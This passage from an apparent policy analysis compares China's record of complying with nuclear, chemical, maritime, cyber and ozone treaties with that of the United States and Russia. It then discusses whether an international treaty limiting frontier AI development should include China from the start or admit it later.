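|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | The United States has not ratified it, and Trump said in October 2025 that it would resume testing. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Britain and France ratified in 1998. | Similar to the United States and Russia, worse than Britain and France |
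| Chemical Weapons Convention | The United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline. Britain blames Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. | China had no comparable stockpile to destroy, and no government has proved a violation |
| Law of the sea | Russia boycotted a case about a Greenpeace ship it had seized, but later paid €2.7 million to settle it. The United States never joined. | Russia eventually settled, though it had far less at stake |
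| 2015 cyber commitment | The United States said it already did not steal trade secrets for its companies. | The promise required more of China |
| Montreal Protocol | Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production and stopped in 2000 with foreign funding. | Russia admitted its problem in advance, while scientists had to discover the emissions from China |

China does not look uniquely unreliable in this comparison. The United States has recently done more than China to weaken the test ban treaty. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, expected that the American position could make it hard for other governments even to reaffirm that the treaty should enter into force.

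The cases are too few and too different to yield a compliance rate. China has complied best when doing so required it to give up little or when exposed violations embarrassed it, and worst when a ruling concerned its territorial claims. A limit on frontier AI would require China to give up a lot and would be hard to monitor, and none of these cases had both features.

### How other governments might respond

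American opponents of slowing down argue that restraint would give China the lead. Chinese membership would weaken this argument only among people who believed that China would comply. In the model of two rivals, a government that fears losing control of its own systems restrains its developers if it sees at least a 50% chance that its rival will do the same. If American officials started at 30%, China's endorsement of a text that required it to give nothing up would raise their estimate to 33%, and they would keep racing. China's entry into a treaty with inspections would raise it to 79%, and they would restrain their developers. Officials who expected to gain more from winning the race would want better inspections before doing so.

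In climate policy, American objections about China continued after China joined an agreement. In 1997 the US Senate resolved, by 95 votes to none, that the United States should not accept binding emission cuts unless developing countries also took on commitments in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol exempted China, and American opponents cited the exemption for years. China later joined the Paris agreement with a target of its own, but when Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, he complained that China could still increase its emissions for another 13 years. American critics would probably raise similar objections to an AI treaty that gave China extra time or weaker duties.

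China's membership could also encourage developing countries to join. Many of them would be less likely to suspect that the treaty was a Western device for keeping AI to a few rich countries. China could also offer them training and technology through WAICO. Their support would help stop developers from moving to countries outside the treaty.

China may also use this influence to avoid scrutiny. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) argues that China adopts the language of the movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, to look committed to disarmament while it modernises its arsenal. Under an AI treaty, friendly governments might vote to protect China from an inspection. A treaty can also gain wide support without China, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did when about 140 countries joined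 before China did in 1992.

China might weaken the text in return for joining. Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties negotiated in larger groups tend to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators soften the terms to satisfy everyone. They call this pattern only suggestive. China's effect on an AI treaty would depend more on what it demanded and whether it could block the result than on the addition of one more country.

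China made such a demand in the test ban negotiations of the 1990s. It wanted on-site inspections to be hard to start, while American negotiators wanted them to be easier to start. The final text requires 30 of the 51 members of an executive council to approve each inspection. By contrast, challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention go ahead by default. But China took part in negotiating that convention too, so its presence does not always produce weak inspections.

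A consensus rule can threaten a treaty text more than any single demand, because it lets one country block the text. India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the negotiating forum in 1996, so other governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Negotiators can get a text adopted over one country's objection, but they cannot make that country join, and India has still not signed.

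### Including China from the start or later

Supporters of including China from the start point out that it has many of the leading AI developers. A limit on training that left them out would slow only China's competitors. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese data centres, and Chinese engineers could help design checks that would work there and that Beijing would trust. Governments resent agreements that others have written for them, as China resented the 1963 test ban.

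The case for starting with like-minded countries is that a small group with similar laws could quickly agree on demanding tests and real penalties, and China could join later on existing terms. This has worked before. China did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but it joined in 1991, after members had agreed to help poorer countries pay for the transition. It also spent fifteen years negotiating its entry to the world trade system and changed many of its laws before joining in 2001.

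In both cases the existing members had something China wanted, either money or access to markets. For AI the obvious equivalent is advanced chips, which American officials refuse to discuss in the talks. China was also a much smaller producer of CFCs in 1987 than it is of AI now, so other countries lost less by joining first. China waited 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a similar wait would make an AI treaty useless for limiting the models companies are building today.

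Whether a treaty should start without China depends on what it requires. Countries can begin testing and reporting without China, but a limit on training needs both China and the United States from the start. In late 2026, a group of like-minded countries would probably have to begin without China or the United States.
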